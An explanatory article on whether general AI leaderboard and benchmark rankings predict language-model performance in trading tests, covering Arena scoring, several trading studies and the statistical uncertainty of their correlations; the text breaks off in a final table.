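# Do general AI benchmark rankings predict performance in trading and other economic decisions?

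## What leaderboards rank and what trading rewards

A large language model is an AI system trained on a great deal of text to answer written prompts in words or computer code. People choosing a model often start from a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by how often people prefer their answers or by their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Some of these people want a model that can manage a portfolio of shares, place bets or run a small business, where it has to make a series of choices and the result comes in money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), a test in which language models trade on current market prices, brought attention to the question of whether a high place on a leaderboard predicts success in that kind of job.

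### How votes become an arena score

Arena is the best-known leaderboard built on human votes. It began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the university research group LMSYS, and later became LMArena (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

To vote, a visitor to the site types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models, labelled A and B. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before picking a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but those votes do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

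Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site's founders asked for comparisons because they saw no way to make thousands of strangers apply the same marking scale. Their data up to January 2024 included about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so the typical vote was based on one question and one reply. Researchers disagree about what voters reward.

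To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a single number, the arena score, and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters. If the models have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and A's chance of winning is one half. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and A's chance is 1/1.56, or about 64%. The 400 in the formula only sets the scale, so that a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes.

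Differences at the top of the table are much smaller than that. In Arena's November list, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. A seven-point lead corresponds to an expected 51% of votes. Even the fifteenth model, at 1,493, should win about 45% of its votes against the leader. The leader's expected share reaches 78% only against models much further down, such as the small Granite 4.1 8B at 1,305.

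Arena calculates the scores by working the formula backwards from the votes. If there were only two models and A had won 64 of 100 votes, its best-fitting lead would be 100 points. With 427 models there are about 91,000 possible pairs, many of which never meet because Arena retires old models as new ones arrive. The software therefore looks for the set of scores that makes the full voting record most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. This allows models that have never met to be compared through common opponents. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200, and the formula predicts that A will win 76% of votes against C.

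Until late 2023, Arena used Elo, the chess rating system. Elo updates a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for people who improve or decline. A released language model mostly stays the same, so Arena switched to Bradley-Terry, which treats a model's strength as fixed and ignores the order of the votes. Both systems use the same form of equation for the chance of winning, and many writers still call Arena scores "Elo scores".

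To further limit the effect of chance, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Arena also prints a "rank spread" next to each rank, showing the best and worst places the model could hold given the margins of error.

### General benchmarks and combined indices

Other rankings use scores on general benchmarks instead of votes. A general benchmark tests knowledge or reasoning across many subjects, usually with an answer key. HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. A second model checks each of the tested model's answers against the key, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly.

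A benchmark can no longer distinguish between the leading models once they all answer nearly every question correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 for this reason. Partly because tests become outdated in this way, several organisations publish indexes that combine many tests and replace the old ones over time.

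Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, averages nine evaluations across four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. HLE-Diamond, a question-and-answer test, counts for 10%. Other evaluations are more practical. In one, models work through business projects with thousands of source files, and in another they change the code of real software projects. The evaluations score models on whether their work is correct or well made, and none of the nine measures money won or lost in a market.

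The research group Epoch AI takes a more statistical route with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which in mid-2026 drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Hardly any model has taken all of them, so a plain average would favour models that happened to take the easy ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a solution from school examinations, where pupils may sit papers of different difficulty. It estimates a capability $C$ for each model and a difficulty $D$ for each benchmark together, along with a slope $\alpha$ for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

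$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

This is the arena formula with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an index of 140 should score 25% on it and one with an index of 150 should score 72%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

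### A day in the life of a trading agent

In a decision task, a model chooses actions under uncertainty and is scored on the economic result. Trading is the example with the most data. Unlike a benchmark question, trading requires repeated choices, and each one determines what the model owns when it makes the next. The market also moves regardless of what the model does. Feedback comes late, and luck obscures much of what the model could learn from it.

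The sample prompts that Yu and colleagues print make this concrete. In their stock-market test the model divides an account among 15 large American companies and cash. It does so as an agent, that is, inside software that feeds it information, keeps a memory of earlier days and carries out its orders. On 24 October 2025 that software put together a prompt with three kinds of information:

- Prices. Apple stood at 263.51 dollars, after closing at 247.77 on 14 October, with the closes in between listed day by day. The other companies followed in the same form.
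- News. A search of Google News over the preceding three days supplied headlines and short extracts for each company. One Apple headline reported a record high on enthusiasm for the iPhone 17; another asked whether Warren Buffett had sold too early.
- Holdings. The day before, the account had 16% in Apple, 11% each in Microsoft and Nvidia, smaller or similar amounts in the other companies, and 3% in cash. It was up 5.6% since the start.

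The prompt then instructs the model to act as a professional portfolio manager, seek a higher expected return per unit of risk, spread its holdings across sectors, and beat an equal split among the available assets over the next one to three months. But the prompt's last line is simply to maximise return, which leaves the model a good deal of room to decide how much risk to take.

The model replies with a short explanation and a list of percentages that add up to 100. It may not borrow or bet on a price falling. Suppose it returns the prompt's example allocation: 25% Apple, 20% Microsoft, 15% Nvidia and 40% cash. The account began with 1,000 dollars and is now worth 1,056, so Apple's 25% is 264 dollars. To raise the Apple holding from about 169 dollars to that amount, the software buys 95 dollars' worth, or 0.36 of a share. It also sells all its shares in the remaining twelve companies. The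 money is simulated and the test charges no fees. The next trading day's prompt contains new prices, new headlines and the updated holdings.

No one tells the model whether its allocation was right. It sees whether the account rose or fell, and would have to work out whether the allocation or the general market was responsible. One day's result says little about whether a choice was good. For example, a choice with a 55% chance of gaining 1% and a 45% chance of losing 1% is a good one, but a trader who makes it on 50 days in a row still has about a one in five chance of having more losing days than winning ones.

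### Measuring a portfolio

Researchers who test trading agents report a few standard measures. A hypothetical account that starts with $1,000 and trades for five days can illustrate all of them.

| Day | Market return | Portfolio return | Portfolio value (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0% | +3.6% | 1,036.00 |
| 2 | −1.0% | −1.4% | 1,021.50 |
| 3 | −2.0% | −2.9% | 991.87 |
| 4 | +1.0% | +1.6% | 1,007.74 |
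| 5 | +2.0% | +2.6% | 1,033.94 |

The return over the whole period is the change in value divided by the starting value, which is 33.94/1,000, or 3.4%. The market gained 1.9% over the same days.

Drawdown is the fall from a peak to a later low. The account peaked at 1,036.00 on day 1 and fell to a low of 991.87 on day 3, a drawdown of 4.3%. Studies usually report the largest one, the maximum drawdown, because it shows the worst loss from a peak that an investor would have had to endure, which the final return doesn't show.

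Volatility is the standard deviation of the daily returns, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average. Here the average is 0.7% a day and the volatility 2.75%. The Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe, combines the two as MathWorld's *Sharpe Ratio* defines it:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\text{average return} - \text{risk-free rate}}{\text{volatility}}$$

The risk-free rate is what the money would have earned without risk, for example in short-term government debt. If that rate is zero, this account has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.7/2.75, or 0.25. Analysts annualize it by multiplying by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year, which gives about 4.0. That figure would be spectacular over several years, but it means almost nothing when calculated from only five days of returns.

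The account beat the market, but not necessarily through good trading. The table shows that it rose more than the market on every good day and fell more on every bad one. Part of any return comes from holding the market, or a style of stock such as technology companies or small firms, and this part is called the market exposure. Its size relative to the market is called beta, which is the slope of a straight line fitted through the pairs of daily returns for the account and the market. In this example beta is 1.5, so when the market moves by 1%, the account tends to move by 1.5% in the same direction.

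Alpha is the return left after subtracting the part that came from market exposure. The portfolio had a beta of 1.5 and the market returned an average of 0.4% a day, so market exposure accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the portfolio's 0.7% daily return. The remaining 0.1% is alpha, though it might shrink or vanish in a fuller calculation that also subtracted the return from the style of stocks the portfolio held. Anyone could have earned the 0.6% without picking stocks, by borrowing some money to hold more of the market. If the market had fallen that week, the same beta would have magnified the account's losses.

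### Comparing two rankings

To ask whether leaderboard rank goes with trading rank, one needs a number for how far two rankings agree. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for exactly reversed orders. Take five models:

| Model | Arena rank | Trading rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
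| B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 14. If $n$ is the number of models, $d$ the difference in ranks, and no two models tie, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{5 \times 24} = 0.3$$

That is a weak positive relation, but with so few models, a small change in the ranking can alter it considerably. If models B and E, which came fourth and third in trading, swapped places, the sum would drop from 14 to 8 and the correlation would double to 0.6.

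Spearman's correlation uses only rank order, so a model comes first whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin. This makes the measure robust to a single extreme return, but it also means that a meaningless gap, such as the seven points between the two leaders on Arena, counts as a full difference in rank.

Psychological and educational testing has two terms for what such a correlation can measure. Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts a later outcome that matters. An entrance exam has predictive validity if the applicants who score high go on to do well in the course. Reliability is how closely a measurement reproduces the same ranking when repeated. The exam is reliable if the same applicants come out in much the same order when they take it again.

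A correlation between leaderboard rankings and trading results is weak evidence about validity unless both measures are reliable. If the same models would rank quite differently in a second trading test a month later, no leaderboard could predict the first ranking except by luck. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that the leaderboard measures something trading does not need, or that the trading test did not measure anything stable.

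### Why people choose a model by its general rank

Developers and corporate buyers watch general benchmark rankings closely, as VentureBeat reported when Artificial Analysis overhauled its index. They rely on them largely because running their own tests is expensive and slow. The rankings are public and current, and they cover far more models than any buyer could try. To test models at trading, a buyer would have to build the agent software, pay for every call to every model and wait weeks or months for market results, by which time newer models would be on sale.

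Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. It is therefore reasonable to suppose that a common ability explains the scores and will help with a new job too. Epoch AI likens its index to an IQ test for this reason, but warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index and still be very capable in its own field.

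The 0.73 may partly reflect how much models have improved over time. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark with results from models released between 2019 and 2025 will agree with almost any other benchmark of similar span, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. The agreement may be much weaker among models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones a buyer chooses between. Artificial Analysis calls its index the most useful single comparison of language models but adds that it "may not apply directly to every use case". To find out whether a leaderboard applies to trading, a trading desk would need to compare its ranking with the same models' ranking by trading results.

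## The studies that report a disconnect

Yu and colleagues made that comparison for 21 models from eight developers. From 18 August to 24 October 2025, a period they count as 50 trading days, each model managed two simulated accounts. One was for American shares and cash, as in the sample prompts above. The other was for bets on Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on yes-or-no questions about politics, finance and technology. All the models used the same agent software, and neither account included trading costs.

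### Twenty-one models in two markets

A Polymarket contract pays one dollar if the buyer's answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, so its price can be read as a probability. In one sample prompt, "Yes" on a US recession in 2025 cost 5 cents. A model that estimated the chance of a recession at 10% should buy, because it would be paying 5 cents for something worth 10 cents on average. If other traders came to agree and the price rose to 10 cents, the model could sell and double its money before the year ended. If the price fell to 2.5 cents, it would lose half its stake. Shares in large companies rarely double or halve in two months.

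Yu and colleagues tracked ten such questions, including one on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine in 2025. On 13 October, most of the agents switched from No to Yes after two hopeful headlines, but the price hardly moved and the switch earned nothing. Four days later, President Zelenskyy visited the White House and most agents added to their Yes holdings. The price rose the next day.

In shares, all 21 models made money, with returns between 1.78% and 6.25%. On Polymarket 17 of them lost money, and four lost more than half their stake. These rows show how little the two results had to do with each other:

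| Model | Return in shares | Rank | Return on Polymarket | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +6.25% | 1 | −33.69% | 15 |
| o3 | +6.04% | 2 | −54.84% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | +5.31% | 3 | −23.96% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.15% | 4 | +1.63% | 3 |
| Grok-4 | +4.30% | 7 | +7.38% | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.63% | 10 | +20.54% | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | +1.78% | 21 | −57.62% | 21 |

Yu and colleagues then compared the models' arena scores with these results. The rank correlation between arena score and return was 0.054 for shares, which is practically no relation. On Polymarket it was −0.38, a moderate tendency for models with higher arena scores to do worse. With 21 models, chance alone could produce either figure.

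It is not entirely clear whether the second coefficient is a correlation with cumulative return or with Sharpe ratio. Yu and colleagues describe both coefficients as correlations with cumulative return, but the accompanying figure plots arena scores against Sharpe ratios. This hardly matters for shares, where the two measures rank the models in nearly the same order, but the measures differ a good deal on Polymarket. Qwen3-235B Thinking had the lowest return there but only the eighth-lowest Sharpe ratio, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 13% of its money with a Sharpe ratio slightly above zero. An account can lose money and still have a positive Sharpe ratio because the ratio uses the simple average of daily returns. For example, an account that falls 50% one day and rises 60% the next is down 20%, but its average daily return is +5%.

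The two trading rankings also disagree with each other. Yu and colleagues report that the correlation between the models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets was close to zero, and ranking the models by return instead gives a Spearman correlation of only 0.17. They infer that each market needs its own strategy. That may be right, but the rankings would also disagree if they had low reliability.

To check whether the agents were guessing at random, Yu and colleagues recalculated each account as if the model's decisions had taken effect some days late. If the choices were random, the delay should not systematically lower returns. On Polymarket, longer delays reduced returns by about 2%, so the agents' reactions to news had some value there. The effect was much weaker for shares, where a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%. If a two-day-old portfolio does as well as a current one, a model with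 better day-to-day judgement has little opportunity to outperform the others.

### Whether reasoning models trade better

Yu and colleagues also conclude that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B Thinking and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer, traded no better than the other models and changed course too much. These three had a volatility above 140 on Polymarket.

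Their results table supports only part of this. In shares, o3 came second, and GPT-5, which they group with o3 when describing the models' settings, came third. The three named models averaged a return of 3.31% in shares, and the other 18 averaged 3.69%. If GPT-5 counts as a fourth reasoning model, the reasoning models lead by 3.81% to 3.60%. Because the result depends on how one model is classified, it is weak evidence either way. o3's volatility on Polymarket was 97, and in shares DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking had the lowest volatility of all 21 models.

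Comparisons between closely related models support the claim better. Qwen3-235B has a thinking version and a version that answers directly. The direct version did better in both markets, returning 3.52% against 1.78% in shares and losing slightly less on Polymarket. DeepSeek-V3.1 likewise beat DeepSeek-R1 in both. Two pairs are a small sample, but the models in each pair come from the same developer.

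Yu and colleagues cite an earlier test that reached the same conclusion. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran a backtest, a replay of past market data, on 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index. Thirteen models each started with 100,000 simulated dollars and traded once a day for 82 trading days, from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Chen and colleagues picked those months because the mainstream models' training data end earlier, so the models could not simply remember the prices. Each model ran three times with different random seeds. The final ranking combined average return, maximum drawdown and the Sortino ratio, a variant of the Sharpe ratio that counts only downward swings as risk.

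The thinking version of Qwen3-235B earned 2.5%, the highest return in the test, and the ordinary version earned 2.4%. Chen and colleagues still ranked the ordinary version higher, mainly because its maximum drawdown was 11.2%, compared with 14.9% for the thinking version. This is weak evidence against reasoning, especially because results varied between runs of the same model. For example, o3's return averaged 1.9%, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points across runs.

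The abstract of this study misstates its main result. Chen and colleagues write there that most models struggle to beat a passive portfolio, which buys equal amounts of all 20 shares and holds them. In the results section they write that most models beat it, and their figures support this. Eight of the 13 models had a higher return than the passive portfolio's 0.4%, and all 13 had a smaller drawdown. GPT-5 was one of the five with a lower return, at 0.3%.

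The models' ranking also depended on the trading period. When Chen and colleagues compared a falling market (January to April 2025) with a rising one (May to August), GPT-OSS-120B moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top. They present their results as a gap between trading performance and the ability to answer financial questions, but they did not calculate a correlation between the two.

Later studies have also mostly found that extra reasoning brings no trading profit. *TraderBench* (2026) tested 12 models on financial tasks that included cryptocurrency and options trading. Letting models think for longer raised their scores for finding information by 26 points but had no effect on their trading. One reason may be that seven of the 12 followed a fixed strategy in cryptocurrencies, which longer thinking couldn't improve. Their scores changed by less than two points when the testers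 manipulated the market data. *The Price of Thought* (2026) cites a study by Sodha in which a thinking model and one that answered directly both ranked stocks. The thinking model's portfolio had no advantage after trading costs.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) scored the quality of the arguments that agents gave for their trades and found a near-zero correlation between those scores and portfolio results. More structured prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84 but did not improve risk-adjusted returns.

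These findings concern only whether a given model trades better when it thinks longer. Leaderboards also compare weak models with strong ones, and switching to a stronger model could improve trading results even if longer thinking does not.

### Disconnects reported without a correlation

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Trader*, gave six models more independence than the other tests did. Each agent received its current holdings, the latest prices and a set of tools, and had to look for news and company data on its own. The agents traded the companies of the Nasdaq-100 index every hour and 50 large Shanghai companies every day from 1 October to 7 November 2025. From 1 to 14 November they also traded ten cryptocurrencies. These were the returns:

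| Model | US shares | Chinese shares | Cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | +9.56% | +1.31% | −14.80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +8.39% | −1.23% | −12.18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.11% | +0.84% | −15.30% |
| GPT-5 | +1.56% | −3.53% | −16.41% |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.39% | −3.86% | −16.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06% | −1.53% | −18.63% |
| Market benchmark | +1.87% | +1.65% | −14.30% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that general intelligence "does not automatically translate" into trading ability. Their leading example is GPT-5, which returned 1.56% trading American shares, while a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 returned 1.87%. They cite well-known benchmarks to show that GPT-5 and three of the other five models are generally strong, but they do not rank all six on general ability or calculate a correlation between that ability and returns.

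GPT-5's shortfall against the fund also doesn't show whether generally stronger models trade better than weaker ones. All six models could have trailed the fund and still finished in exact order of general ability, in which case a leaderboard would have predicted their trading ranking perfectly.

The models' order was fairly stable across the three markets. The rankings for American shares and cryptocurrencies differed only in that the top two models swapped places, a rank correlation of 0.94. The ranking for Chinese shares had a correlation of 0.77 with the American ranking and 0.66 with the cryptocurrency ranking. Fan and colleagues emphasise that success did not carry over from one market to another, and point to DeepSeek-V3.1, which gained 8.39% in the United States but lost money in China. But nearly every model did worse in China, and DeepSeek-V3.1 still came third of six there. Six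 models are very few, and the tests took place within the same six weeks or so, but the agreement is weak evidence that some lasting trait of the models, whether skill or appetite for risk, affected the results.

A single day could greatly affect the results of tests this short. On 10 October the Nasdaq fell by more than 3%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had searched the news that day and found President Trump's threat of "massive tariffs" on Chinese goods. It cut its technology shares from about 99% of the account to 70%, bought shares in a food company and a utility, and kept 17% in cash. Fan and colleagues say these trades helped the model stand out in the later results. Two weeks later, the same model moved into Chinese banks and energy companies based on one news report and missed a rally.

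*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to testing general benchmarks. It compares each model's average score on four tests of knowledge, coding, mathematics and factual recall with the returns of agents that traded American shares and funds at live prices. The agents traded with 10,000 simulated dollars from 19 November 2025 to 9 January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average score of 77.2 and earned 0.7%. GPT-5 scored 73.5 and lost 1.0%. DeepSeek-V3 scored lower than both but earned 14.2%. A fund tracking the S&P 500 rose by 4.3% over the same period.

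Jiang and colleagues call this a "Capabilities-Performance Paradox" but give no coefficient. By their account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 sold during a fall in November and were still holding back when prices recovered. They attribute this to training, arguing that a model that learns to predict the most likely next word will drift towards the consensus, which market prices already reflect. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because DeepSeek-V3 was trained the same way. A simpler reading is that the two models were less invested while the market rose, which would be little evidence of how well they reasoned.

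*Testing AI in the Real World* (HKU Business School, 2026), a University of Hong Kong press release, reports a different winner. Ten models traded major currency pairs, precious metals and an American share index at live prices. The test began in April 2026, and the published results cover six weeks. Each model started with $100,000 and could use leverage, taking positions larger than its account, which increases both gains and losses. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2, whose predecessors had done well in the two previous tests. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost heavily.

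HKU Business School concludes that the results "do not fully align" with its laboratory's earlier rankings of reasoning ability. It gives no correlation coefficient, and the wording would fit anything short of perfect agreement. The school also names Qwen as the most profitable model in one passage and Kimi K2.5 in another. GPT-5.4 finished near break-even because it kept its positions small. When some models gain and others lose, a cautious model will land in the middle whatever the quality of its forecasts, so its rank mostly reflects how much it bet. The school warns against treating six weeks as a measure of long-term investment ability.

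### Other attempts to measure the link

Of the studies with live market returns described so far, only LiveTradeBench quantifies the relationship between returns and a general ranking. An experiment in artificial markets by an economist at Durham University also estimates such a relationship and finds that it is positive.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had three agents at a time trade a contract that paid either 1 or 0. Each agent received private clues, and the three agents' clues together determined the payout. The agents traded in turn, so an agent that saw the price rise could try to work out what the previous buyer knew. The main experiment, in January 2026, ran 1,772 markets with eight models, ranging from one with 4 billion parameters to Gemini 3 Flash. Galanis measured general ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time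 combined ten evaluations.

Agents whose models scored higher on the index made larger profits. Their profits fell as the group's average score rose, which makes sense when traders earn money at one another's expense. Galanis found it surprising that the index predicted profits, because it contains no test of reasoning about what other people know.

Several features made a relationship easier to detect here than in LiveTradeBench. The clues always led to a correct answer, whereas a sound judgement about Apple's shares can lose money for months. Luck also largely averages out over many repeated markets. Finally, the models differed widely in ability and traded against one another. In the stock market, language models also trade against professional investors, and the gap between two good models may be small compared with the gap between either model and the best-informed trader.

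Even in these markets, greater ability helped only up to a point. Galanis used four levels of difficulty, and in April 2026 added 576 markets with three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier ones at the three easier levels. At the hardest level, which required long chains of reasoning about what the others knew, they settled on the right price no more often than the earlier models, though their wrong prices were less extreme, staying near 0.5.

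Two studies from autumn 2026 give results by model without relating them to a general ranking. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, asked agents to build forecasting programs from market data with the names and dates removed. One part of the study compared four Claude models. On the three prompts that left the agents most freedom, the median rank correlation between forecasts and actual outcomes was 0.134 for Fable 5.1, 0.124 for Opus 5.5, 0.116 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.108 for Haiku 4.5, which matches the order of Anthropic's range from top to bottom. But chance mattered at least as much as the model on seven of the ten prompts, where the choice of model explained less than half of the variation between runs.

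In the same study, agents also staked virtual money on their forecasts. Opus 5.5 agents gained 20.2% on average, Kimi K3 agents 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol agents 2.2%. Bencsik and colleagues attribute Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol mainly to better predictions, which is some evidence that models differ in a skill relevant to trading. But the stakes paid out according to a forecasting score, and the agents never held any investments.

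*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine leading models design strategies for Chinese shares using feedback from 2022 and 2023, then scored the strategies on 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, but here too even the best model failed to beat a portfolio with equal amounts of every share. The training data of models released in 2026 also probably includes information about 2024.

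### From the results to a general conclusion

The claim drawn from these studies has become stronger in later citations. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that high arena scores "do not imply superior trading outcomes", which a single highly rated model with poor returns is enough to establish. A year later, Bencsik and colleagues cite the same work as showing that strong general benchmark scores "do not predict how well a model trades". Their version replaces arena scores, which are based on votes, with benchmark scores. It also means that there is no statistical relationship, whereas Yu and colleagues claimed only that a high score does not guarantee superior trading. Yu and colleagues made this reading easier by treating the arena score as a measure of general ability throughout their discussion.

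HKU Business School goes beyond trading and argues that traditional benchmarks no longer suffice to evaluate agents that make real-world decisions. Getting from the trading results to a conclusion that broad takes five premises:

1. **The correlations are precise enough.** An estimate near zero is evidence of no useful relationship only if the test would probably have detected one. With few models and a short period, a leaderboard could be a fair guide to trading and still show a correlation near zero.
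2. **Returns measure skill at making decisions.** If they mostly reflect luck, or how much of a rising market each model happened to hold, then even a perfect measure of skill would fail to predict them.
3. **Arena scores measure general reasoning.** Voters may reward other things, such as a pleasant style. In that case the disconnect is between trading and popularity, and a ranking based on difficult tests might do better.
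4. **Trading stands for economic decisions in general.** A share price already contains much of what well-informed people know, so an agent can reason well and earn nothing extra. A shopkeeper who works out how much stock to order faces no such obstacle.
5. **The result belongs to the model.** Every agent also depends on its prompts, tools and memory. If different agent software would put the same models in a different order, the ranking describes the combination of model and software.

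The conclusion is that general rankings do not predict how well a model makes economic decisions.

Supporting the narrow claim that arena scores fail to predict a model's trading skill requires that the measurements are precise enough, that returns reflect skill, and that the results are attributable to the model. Extending the claim from arena scores to general reasoning also requires the third premise, and extending it from trading to the rest of the economy requires the fourth. If any premise is false, the conclusion is unsupported, though it could still be true.

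One practical finding doesn't depend on any of the five. Arena scores from August 2025 would have given someone choosing among these 21 models almost no help in picking the ones that earned the most in shares by late October. On Polymarket, that person would more likely than not have done better by picking from the lower half of the arena ranking.

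## How much the reported correlations can show

The first of the five premises is that the correlations are precise enough, and checking it is mostly arithmetic. Yu and colleagues report two correlations, 0.054 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket, without margins of error. The margins and worked examples below are new calculations from published figures, except those credited to a source.

### The margin of error with 21 models

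A different set of 21 models would have produced somewhat different correlations. A 95% confidence interval indicates how much they could vary. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true correlation in 95% of samples.

Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, an estimate near either end of the scale has more room to err in one direction than in the other. Statisticians get around this by converting the correlation $r$ to a stretched scale, called Fisher's $z$, on which errors are roughly symmetrical:

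$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r} \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \sqrt{\frac{1 + r^2/2}{n - 3}}$$

The standard error is the typical size of the error, and $n$ is the number of models. This version comes from the statisticians Bonett and Wright. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* reports that it gives fairly accurate intervals for correlation measures that resist outliers.

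For shares, $z$ is 0.054, with a standard error of 0.236. The range within 1.96 standard errors of $z$ is −0.41 to 0.52, which converts back to correlations between −0.39 and 0.47. The same steps for Polymarket give an interval from −0.71 to 0.08.

The share results are compatible with the leaderboard being either a moderately good guide to returns or a mildly misleading one. Arena scores predicted these returns much less well than one benchmark usually predicts another, and the results are evidence against a correlation as high as 0.68, the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks of different kinds. The Polymarket interval is almost entirely negative but includes zero, so it is only weak evidence that higher-rated models really do worse there. With 21 models, a correlation must be above about 0.43 or below about −0.43 to be statistically significant.

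Both intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes the models are independent. The 21 models come from eight developers, and models from the same developer tend to share training data and methods. OpenAI's models took the first three places in shares, and both of Google's finished in the bottom four. If all of a developer's models were interchangeable, the test would have eight independent data points, and the interval around 0.054 would run from −0.68 to 0.73. The right interval lies between that and the first one.

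### Fifty days of returns

The returns are also uncertain measurements, and the uncertainty is easiest to check for the Sharpe ratio. The average of $T$ daily returns has a standard error equal to the volatility divided by $\sqrt{T}$. The Sharpe ratio divides that average by the volatility, so its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{T}$. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) derives the full expressions, which add a term too small to matter for daily data. Over 50 days, the standard error is 0.141 for the daily ratio, or about 2.2 when annualised by multiplying by $\sqrt{252}$.

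The 21 share accounts had annualised Sharpe ratios between 0.60 and 2.64, a range smaller than one standard error.

*Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) shows that multiplying a Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of observations gives a t-statistic, which is an average divided by its standard error. GPT-4.1, the most successful account, had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.64, or 0.166 per day, which corresponds to a t-statistic of 1.18. The usual threshold for significance is about 2, so even this account did not reliably earn more than the risk-free rate. It would have needed about 140 trading days at the same ratio to pass the threshold, and an account with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 would need nearly four years.

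Results from longer tests agree with the formula. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) calculated intervals for the Sharpe ratios of 26 backtested trading runs, most of them about a year long, by repeatedly resampling their daily returns. The median width was 3.9, the same as the formula gives for one year. For 50 days, the formula gives 8.8.

The formula assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution and that one day's return is unrelated to the next. *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018) warns that real returns often violate these assumptions, so much that ranking funds by their estimated Sharpe ratios is questionable.

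### Why a difference is easier to measure

A ranking depends on the differences between accounts, which can be much more precise than the individual results because any luck the accounts share cancels out. All 21 agents chose from the same 15 shares on the same days. If two accounts have 90% of their money in the same shares and those shares fall by 3%, each account loses 2.7% and the gap barely changes.

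How much cancels depends on $c$, the correlation between the two accounts' daily returns. For the annualised Sharpe ratios in a test of $T$ days,

$$\text{standard error of the difference} \approx \sqrt{252} \times \sqrt{\frac{2(1 - c)}{T}}$$

At $c = 0$ the error is 3.2, which is larger than for a single account because two separate errors combine. It shrinks quickly as the accounts become more alike:

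| Correlation of daily returns | Standard error of the difference | Share of the variation in Sharpe ratios left after luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | none |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | none |
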